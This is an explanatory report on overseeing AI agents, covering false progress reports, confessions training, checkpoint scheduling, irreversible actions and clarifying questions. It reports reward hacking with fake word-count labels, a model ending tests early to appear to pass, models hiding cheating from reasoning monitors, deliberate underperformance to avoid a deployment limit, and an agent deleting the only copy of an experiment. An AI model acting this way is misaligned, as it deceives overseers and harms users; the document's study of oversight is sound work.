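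### Why a report can be false

An agent reports on its own work, so any mistaken belief it formed while working can end up in its progress reports. If an agent booking a room for an employee mistakes the hotel's "request received" page for a confirmation, it will report in good faith that the room is booked, and the employee will be left without one.

Some false claims of completion come from training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" after the first sentence and "(18)" after the second, but those sentences have 11 and 19 words in OpenAI's English translation.

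The labels falsely reported finished work, and the training had encouraged them. The researchers had deliberately chosen a weak AI judge to score the answers, and it was not very good at counting. The model learned that printing the required number could earn a better score than writing a sentence of the required length. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

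A report can also be true but leave out what mattered. A booking agent might choose a hotel because it appeared first on the page, then report that it had good ratings for the price. The ratings would be real, but the employee would not learn why the agent chose the hotel.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for this kind of omission in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. This reasoning is not quite a progress report, because the model produces it while working towards an answer, not as a message to the user. But products often display it during the wait, and people read it to find out what the model is doing.

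Researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions and looked for cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match. The model mentioned the hint in only about one in four of those cases, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). It is now several generations old, so the figure should not be applied to current models. The method is still useful because the researchers knew what had changed the answer and could compare it with the model's account.

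Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that sometimes ended its tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. An admission in the reasoning is therefore worth taking seriously, but its absence doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

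### Training on the written reasoning

If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model can improve its score by writing about it less, whether or not it cheats less. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

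| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Terms about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end, the 100 had risen to 126, with about 80 mentioned and about 46 unmentioned. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall from 89 to about 80 and might have thought the training was working.

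Google compared this with a similar run in which the training no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This is only one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in another model. But Naru News describes a similar result from OpenAI in 2025. When training penalised a model's reasoning about cheating, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating.

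Ratings from users could put the same kind of pressure on progress reports. Suppose employees give an agent poor ratings when it reports going over budget, and the developer trains it further on those ratings. The agent could improve its ratings either by staying within budget or by leaving the overspending out of its reports. An employee who reads only the reports would find it hard to tell which it had done.

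### Evidence and separate checks

The simplest remedy is for the agent to attach evidence to each important claim. An agent that reports a hotel booking can include the confirmation number and a link to the hotel's own record. A coding agent can attach its test output, and a research agent can attach the file it claims to have analysed. The person can then check the claim, often in a few seconds.

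Evidence works well for showing that something happened, but less well for showing that it was the right thing. A genuine booking confirmation shows that the agent booked a room, even if the hotel is in the wrong town. The agent also chooses what to attach, and could send the output of nine tests that passed while leaving out a tenth that failed. The evidence should therefore come from a complete record where possible.

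A separate check reduces the agent's control over what the reader sees. Another program, another model or a person examines the work itself and compares it with the report. For the trip, a short program could look for a matching payment on the company card and check whether the reservation exists in the hotel's system. It would not need to interpret the agent's explanation, so a persuasive explanation could not hide a discrepancy.

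A check has to be good at what it checks. OpenAI's weak judge was separate from the model that wrote the chef's letter, but it counted poorly and the labels misled it. A few lines of ordinary code would have counted the words correctly. A second language model also gives less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first or relies on the same incomplete request, as with the three agents that approve the airport hotel.

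Many claims can't be checked with a few lines of code, such as whether an agent followed the spirit of an instruction, or whether it noticed an ambiguity and chose the easier reading without saying so. In those cases, it would help if the agent had a reason to report the problem itself.

### Rewarding honesty separately

In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment in which it trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The model writes the confession in response to a system message. It must list every stated or implied instruction that its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and report any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

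During training, the model earns one reward for its answer and another for its confession. The first depends on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A separate judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the answer's reward. If the model cheats in its answer and admits it, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission.

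Rewarding the admission is meant to remove the model's reason for hiding the cheating. If admitting it reduced the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to keep quiet, as in the run that Google analysed.

The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be easier than deceiving the judge. If a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, a model that learns to maximise its reward will use the trick.

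Now suppose the model has to confess, and a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. An honest confession earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. That threshold is easy to meet because the model can show how the trick works, and a judge can confirm one specific fault far more easily than it can search an entire program for faults.

The experiment with the chef's letter tested this idea. The same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge with false word counts, so the judge scored the answers less accurately. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure. In its confession about the letter, the model said that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

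OpenAI also tested the trained model on several sets of tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as breaking instructions or making things up. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. The share of violations it failed to admit is therefore higher. For example, if it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

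OpenAI found that most of the missing admissions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to exposing deliberate shortcuts than honest errors. An agent can confess to a budget overrun it has detected, but if it has no information about the meetings in Cascais, it can at most report that it had no address.

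A later analysis by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to admit failing a particular objective instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by stating that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit, so in terms of the three-level model, it reported what it had done but not why.

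Reading the model's reasoning can fill some of those gaps. Barak and colleagues gave an AI monitor the confessions, the written reasoning or both, and tested how well it could detect features of the model's behaviour. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning, although confessions improved the results in some cases. Many of these tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which is not the kind of wrongdoing that confessions cover. A confession also follows a fixed form, so it may omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions still worked, though, when the model wrote no reasoning at all.

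| Remedy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attached evidence | Claims that something happened, such as a payment | The agent chooses what to attach |
| Separate check | Results that a program or person can test directly | The checker may lack the skill or share the same false assumption |
| Separate reward for honesty | Shortcuts and broken instructions that the agent knows about | The agent cannot admit a mistake it has not noticed |

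OpenAI calls its experiment with confessions a proof of concept, and it trained the model with relatively little data and computing power. A confession also comes after the answer, so it exposes bad behaviour but does not prevent it. For an agent with a company card, a confession would be more useful just before a payment, when it could list the missing address as an uncertainty and the employee could still supply it. OpenAI tested confessions on finished answers, so the results don't show how well they would work halfway through a task.

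## How often should an agent stop to have its work checked?

A person can miss a progress report, but at a checkpoint the agent waits until someone has looked at its work. Each stop takes up the person's time, but with fewer stops, an early mistake can affect more of the later steps before anyone catches it.

How often people check an agent's work varies in practice. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. But Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) say in *When Should Users Check?* that most commercial agents leave the checking until the end, and they tried to calculate a better schedule.

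### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three real agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person did five tasks, making 40 trials in all: planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking video game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

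Most people first confirmed the result by comparing it with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by reading through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. Then they corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and what the agent did. In a travel task, the list recorded a click on July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9, so someone who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

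Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was not much more attractive, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves. The best schedule for most tasks is therefore probably somewhere in between.

### Calculating the best schedule

The model measures how much time a schedule is likely to cost. It needs five quantities, which can differ from step to step but are constant in this simplified version:

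- p is the probability that the agent gets a step right, provided that everything before it is right.
- C is the time the person takes to confirm the work at a checkpoint.
- D is the time the person takes to inspect one step while looking for an error.
- K is the time the person takes to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent takes to redo one step.

Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. T(i, j) is the expected time from there to the end of the task, and V(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) for any choice of j. The formula is:

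> T(i, j) = C + P(all correct) × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(m is the first error) × [(m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The person confirms the work, whatever the outcome |
| P(all correct) × V(j) | If every step since the last check is right, only the work after step j remains |
| P(m is the first error) | The steps before m are right and m is wrong |
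| (m − i) × D | The person inspects each step from the last verified point up to the error |
| K | The person tells the agent what to change |
| (j − m + 1) × R | The agent redoes the wrong step and everything after it, up to the checkpoint |
| V(m − 1) | The task continues from the last correct step, with further checks |

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

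A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, because the agent can either stop or carry on after each of the first 15 steps. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by solving small parts of the problem once and reusing the answers. It starts after the final check, where V is zero because no work remains. It then finds the best choice with one step left, uses that to find the best choice with two steps left, and continues back to the beginning. For 16 steps, it evaluates only 136 pairs of start and checkpoint.

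### A two-step example

Suppose the booking agent first chooses the dates and then finds a hotel for them. It gets each step right with probability 0.8, and confirming and diagnosing each take one unit of time. The example omits correction time, which does not affect the best schedule because the person has to explain every correction eventually.

First, let redoing a step also cost 1. With only the hotel step left, there is one check. There is a 0.2 chance that it finds an error, which costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and then the person has to check the step again:

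> V = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V), so 0.8V = 1.4 and V = 1.75

Now take the whole task with a single check at the end. There is a 0.2 chance that the dates are wrong, in which case the agent redoes both steps. There is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance that the dates are right and the hotel is wrong, in which case the person inspects two steps and the agent redoes one:

> T = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75) = 2.36 + 0.2T, so T = 2.95

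With a check after each step, the person confirms the dates first. There is a 0.8 chance that the task moves on to the hotel, and a 0.2 chance that the agent has to redo the dates:

> T = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + T) = 2.8 + 0.2T, so T = 3.5

The single check is cheaper. But if the agent takes five units to redo a step, the result changes:

| | Redoing a step costs 1 | Redoing a step costs 5 |
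|---|---|---|
| Hotel step alone | 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 | (1 + 0.2 × 6) ÷ 0.8 = 2.75 |
| Check only at the end | 2.36 ÷ 0.8 = 2.95 | (1 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.16 × 9.75) ÷ 0.8 = 5.95 |
| Check after each step | 2.8 ÷ 0.8 = 3.5 | (1 + 0.8 × 2.75 + 0.2 × 6) ÷ 0.8 = 5.5 |

The extra check is now worthwhile because it stops the agent from searching for hotels with the wrong dates. The two policies take the same total number of units when redoing a step takes 3.2 units.

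Some steps may be more reliable than others. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, where the probabilities of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85 and all the costs are 1. The best schedule has one check after step 2, when the two least reliable steps are done, and another at the end. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the agent goes back to step 2, and the next check comes after step 3.

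A developer has to estimate these probabilities. Zhou and colleagues suggest basing the first estimates on benchmark results and updating them as the agent succeeds or fails in use. For example, a developer might start with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, an estimate of 90%. After ten more successes, the estimate would rise to 19 out of 20, or 95%, and the agent could go longer between checks.

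### Testing the schedule on people

In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and Overcooked. The researchers fixed the agents' speed and error rates and chose where the errors would occur. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's intermediate checks as well. Both trials had an error in the same place.

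| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.64% |

Overall, intermediate checks cut the average time from about 265 seconds to 229, or 13.54%. People spent more total time confirming, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

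Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased it by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and a final check would have sent the agent back only a few steps.

These figures probably overstate the saving in ordinary use. All six paired trials contained an error, and each participant did only one error-free trial. At the success rates in the table, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only slow those down.

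Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most also said the checks did not disrupt their flow. But they were in a 15-minute session with nothing else to do, and an employee who has to leave a meeting to approve a list of hotels may feel differently.

The study did not compare the model's schedule with other intermediate checks, such as one every four steps. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison by simulation, running schedules with randomly placed checks 5,000 times each. Too few checks meant repeating long stretches of work, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. When all the steps are about equally reliable, having roughly the right number of checks seems to matter more than putting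 them in exactly the right places.

### People do not always recognise errors

The model assumes that people who check incorrect work will notice that it is wrong. This was reasonable in the main study, where participants had a description of the expected result. It was less reliable with the real agents, where people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotels, and it was unclear whether a slightly more expensive room with better transport was a mistake.

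In a more demanding test, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

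Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time on the repair, but a check that finds a subtle error is still likely to take longer than a glance at the result. If a developer measures only how quickly people click "approve", the model will underestimate how long checks take and overestimate how effective they are.

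A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

A missed error also makes later problems harder to diagnose. In the model, everything before a successful check counts as correct, so the next diagnosis starts from that point. If the employee approves the wrong dates and later notices that the hotel is unavailable, they will search the hotel steps for a mistake that isn't there. A checkpoint should therefore cover something the person can judge. The employee can easily tell whether "Tuesday to Thursday, meetings in Lisbon" is right, but may know nothing about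 a hotel's cancellation policy.

### Errors spread, but not always

In the model, one wrong step makes all later work wrong until somebody corrects it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using records of real agent runs with each step labeled correct or incorrect.

| Type of work | Chance of an error after a correct step | Chance of an error after a wrong step |
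|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors spread, but many steps that followed a wrong one were still correct, and agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents recovered much more often than computer-use agents, because they could detect mistakes from failing tests and error messages. A human check adds less when the software will soon expose the mistake anyway.

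Some errors barely affect later steps. If a shopping agent chooses the wrong stapler, the printer paper it adds next can still be right. In Zhou's study, however, marking a step as wrong made the agent redo all the later steps too. Finding an error late therefore meant redoing more work than necessary, which made intermediate checks look more useful. An agent that could replace the stapler and keep the paper would need fewer checks.

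Rahman and colleagues also found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended with a step that looked correct on its own, so checking only the last step would not have revealed the failure.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The model counts only time, but some mistakes cost money or do harm that cannot be repaired. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them, which gives a rough guide to where those checkpoints belong.

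| What undoing the action takes | Example from the Lisbon trip | Sensible time for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Searching for flights | None needed for the action itself |
| An exact reversal, usually cheap | Adding a hotel to a shortlist | The next scheduled checkpoint |
| Compensation, which always costs something | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | Before the action, if the possible loss is worth more than the check |
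| Nothing will undo it | Emailing the client the wrong dates | Before the action |

The timing matters because Zhou's checks come after the work they examine, which is too late for a non-refundable payment.

Suppose a room costs £300, a check takes 30 seconds, and the employee's time is worth £30 an hour, so each check costs 25p. If the employee would notice any mistake, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong booking is above 1 in 1,200. If the employee would notice only 40% of mistakes, roughly the share that Dissanayake's participants fixed, the threshold rises to 1 in 480. Even a very reliable agent should probably stop before making this payment.

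The cost of undoing an action may also be uncertain. For example, a hotel might waive its cancellation fee or refuse any refund. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes an optimistic cost, based on the cheapest successful recovery, from a pessimistic one, based on the worst outcome. If the worst case has no acceptable limit, the agent can ask a person to decide before it acts.

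Mandatory checks need not be frequent. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents and models. Only a tiny fraction of the actions had irreversible consequences, such as messages to people outside the organisation, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a program that stops an agent before actions that are hard to undo. In recorded runs, they could trace 29 attacks to a particular action. The program stopped that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing stopped it in 18. The program added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Keeping requests few is valuable because people who see too many start approving them without looking, as *The 2026 Singapore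 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns.

The difficulty is recognising which actions are dangerous. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large folder that held the only copy of a long experiment. Deleting a folder is often harmless, so a rule based only on the command could miss the danger. A developer can make the agent keep a backup before it deletes anything, so it can undo the deletion.

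### When agents rarely make mistakes

Zhou's simulated agents would have finished only about a third of their tasks without an error. More recent agents are far more reliable. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of computer tasks that took more than 60 steps on average. If errors were independent, that success rate would mean it got about 99.7% of steps right. Newer models have since overtaken GPT 5.5.

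A more reliable agent needs far fewer routine checks. In Zhou's simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of the steps right. When the agent got 99% right, it had only the final check. But this depends on the task's length. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an 85% chance of completing 16 steps without an error, but only a 13% chance of completing 200.

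For longer tasks, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a simple rule. In their model, the agent's work gets a check every k steps. If the check finds an error, the agent discards everything since the previous check and tries that stretch again. Let n be the number of steps in the task, c the cost of a check measured in steps, and e the chance of an error in each step. The expected cost is:

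> (n ÷ k) × (k + c) ÷ (1 − e)ᵏ

The task has n ÷ k stretches. Each stretch takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − e)ᵏ attempts, and each attempt is equivalent to k + c steps of work. When errors are rare, the best gap between checks is about the square root of c ÷ e. The table shows the exact formula's results, rounded to the nearest step.

| Chance of an error per step | Best gap if a check costs as much as 1 step | Best gap if a check costs as much as 4 steps |
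|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| 1% | 9 steps | 18 steps |
| 0.27% | 19 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.01% | 99 steps | 198 steps |

The number of checks needed grows with the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors still needs about a tenth as many checks. Zhou's model would usually give somewhat longer gaps between checks, since it assumes the agent keeps the correct steps before the error.

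Zhao and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. When they counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the best gaps between checks, of those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. A program with perfect accuracy did the checking, so the experiment supports the rule's arithmetic but provides little evidence about human checkers.

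People also take longer to review more work. Zhao and colleagues show that if review time grows in direct proportion to the number of steps, the best policy is to check every step. Waiting saves only the time that each check takes regardless of its length, such as the time to stop other work and remember what the agent was doing. An employee who is already at the screen can check often, but one who has to leave a meeting should get fewer, larger requests.

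The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Hu and colleagues studied failed runs by six models and found that over four-fifths began with a mistake in perception, planning or deciding when to stop, while the rest began with slips such as a wrong click. The higher-level mistakes went a median of 17 steps before becoming visible, and 60% became visible only at the final step. When they restarted agents partway through their own failed runs, none of the six models recovered without help more than 23.7% of the time.

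Telling an agent where it had made a mistake helped more than telling it only that it had made one. So at a checkpoint, "the hotel search assumes the meetings are in Lisbon" is a much more useful correction than "this looks wrong". If the agent is reliable, it makes sense for the person to spend less time checking clicks and searches and more time checking the plan and its assumptions. If the agent has already detected that it lacks a detail it needs, such as an address, it should ask for it without waiting for a checkpoint.

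## When should an agent ask instead of guessing?

An agent asks a clarifying question to get information it lacks. For a hotel search, "Where are the meetings?" is most useful before the search begins. A checkpoint is for verifying work the agent has already done, so a checkpoint after the search shows whether it used the answer properly. A request for permission serves a third purpose, because an agent may know exactly which room to book and still need approval to pay for it.

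Asking for approval when the agent needs information leads to bad answers. If the agent asks "Shall I book the airport hotel?" when it needs to know where the meetings are, an employee who is thinking about the budget may say yes.

An agent needs a way to decide which questions are worth interrupting the employee for. If it asked about everything, it would rarely guess wrong, but the employee would save little effort by having it book the trip.

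### Horvitz's rule

The best-known rule for this choice comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The rule guided LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

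The rule gives each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good that outcome is for the user. The values below are only an illustration:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the appointment. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely they are:

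- Fill it in: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Ask: p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9
- Do nothing: p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.5p

The program chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so the thresholds lie where two options are equally good. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.5p = 0.9, which gives p = 0.2. Asking and acting are equally good when p = 0.9. The program should therefore do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and fill in the appointment above 90%.

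For other utilities, the threshold between asking and acting is:

> p = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is how much better asking is than acting when the user does not want the action, and b is how much better acting is than asking when the user does want it. In the example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is driving and a question is worth only 0.6, asking is never the best option. The program then has a single threshold between doing nothing and acting. The threshold is where p = 1 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 67%.

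LookOut could also do only part of a task. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the most likely week and let the user pick the slot. A booking agent could similarly prepare a shortlist of hotels without choosing one.

### The price of a wrong guess

A booking agent that already has its instructions usually has to choose between asking and guessing. Suppose booking the wrong hotel wastes 60 minutes of the employee's time and answering a question takes 3. If the agent estimates a 90% chance that it has the right area, guessing wastes an expected 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so it should ask. At 97%, the expected loss is 1.8 minutes, so it should guess. The break-even point is 95%, where the expected loss from guessing is also 3 minutes.

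The time lost to a question or a mistake can vary. If the room is refundable and a mistake wastes only 20 minutes, the break-even point falls to 85%. A question can also take up far more of the employee's time than answering it does. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which software developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug. If the employee needs another 12 minutes to get back to work, the question takes up 15 minutes in all. If a mistake would waste an hour, the agent should then ask only when it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

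This arithmetic assumes that any answer will settle the matter. A more general method calculates the value of information, an idea from decision theory in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents:

> Net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

To find the first term, the agent considers each possible answer, works out what it would then do and how well that would turn out, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process until no question has a positive net value.

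A question is useful only if some answer would change what the agent does. Asking whether the employee eats breakfast would tell the agent something new, but if every hotel on the list includes breakfast, the answer wouldn't affect which one it chooses. An agent that only tries to reduce its uncertainty could still ask.

The drone in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle. It searches a burning warehouse for an injured person and cannot tell whether a patch of smoke is safe to fly through. It plans one route assuming the smoke is safe and another assuming it is dangerous, and asks only if the routes differ enough to matter. In simulation, it completed every mission with an average of 1.4 questions. A drone that asked about every uncertainty also completed every mission but averaged 2.0 questions,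 and one that never asked completed 77%.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed threshold needs new tuning whenever the stakes or the burden of asking changes, but their method includes both in its calculation.

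An agent can sometimes save the person time by guessing instead of asking, if the person will review its choice anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the assistance game, in which the agent does not fully know the person's goal, and lets the user correct the agent after it acts. Suppose the employee will see the hotel before payment and can reject it, which takes four minutes. Even if the agent is only 50% sure, guessing would lose two minutes on average, less than the three minutes a question would take.

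In tests on household tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, and it asked roughly five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they were set to think more. A language model played the user in these tests, so they show that the method chooses useful questions but not how real people would respond.

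### Where the calculation fails

The calculation works only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated agent, for example, is right 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. If an agent is right only 85% of the time when it reports 97%, guessing actually wastes nine minutes on average, and the agent skips a question it should have asked.

Good calibration on a list of options does not help if the right one is missing. The booking agent might compare only the airport and the city centre, and give the centre 97%. If it never considered Cascais, it would book the wrong hotel even though its calculations were correct. A broad question such as "Where are the meetings?" leaves more room for an answer outside the list than "Airport or centre?"

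The person may not know the answer either. If the employee says "I'm not sure", the question has taken three minutes and the agent still has to guess. If the agent is 90% confident in its guess, a useful answer saves six minutes, so the question is worth asking only if the employee is more than 50% likely to know. For software agents, *Asking What Matters* (2026) considers what users typically know as well as what the task requires. An employee can usually say where a client's office is, but the agent should look up the hotel's check-in hours itself.

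A confident wrong answer is harder to deal with. *CAPTURE* (2026) models a question as having a fixed penalty and an answer that may be wrong. If the employee gives the wrong town one time in 20, an agent that always follows the answer loses three minutes to the question and, on average, another three to the mistakes. That six-minute total is the same as for guessing at 90% confidence. The agent can do better by combining the answer with its own evidence, such as a different address in the client's emails.

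### KnowNo's calibrated threshold

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to decide when to ask that works even if a model's confidence is unreliable. The system, KnowNo, helps a robot follow spoken or written instructions. For example, a person might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

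KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. A language model writes up to four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score passes a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

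The threshold comes from example scenarios in which the right option is known. Suppose the developer has 400 examples and wants the right option to pass in at least 85% of new cases. In the simplest version, the system sets the threshold just low enough for the right option to pass in 341 of the examples, slightly more than 85%. If the threshold is 0.25 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both pass, so the robot asks.

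If the model is unreliable and often gives the right option a low score in the examples, the threshold has to fall, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters regardless of the options they labelled. The system still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

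The guarantee is that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. It depends on several assumptions:

- The new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, so a threshold set in one kitchen may not suit a hospital.
- The person always gives the right answer when the robot asks.
- The text given to the model includes all the relevant objects.
- The robot can physically carry out the action it chooses.

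The last assumption failed in the kitchen experiment. The target was 85%, and the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials, but it completed the task in only 76%. Without help, it chose the right plan in 62%. A simpler threshold method matched KnowNo's 87% but asked for help in 81% of trials, compared with KnowNo's 67%. Both methods asked often partly because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

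The guarantee also holds only on average over many tasks, and it treats all mistakes alike. A robot could meet an 85% target whether its errors involve teacups or metal bowls in microwaves. Horvitz's rule accounts for how serious each mistake is but gives no guarantee about the probabilities. An agent that can make both minor and serious mistakes would need a stricter target for the serious ones.

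### Choosing the right question

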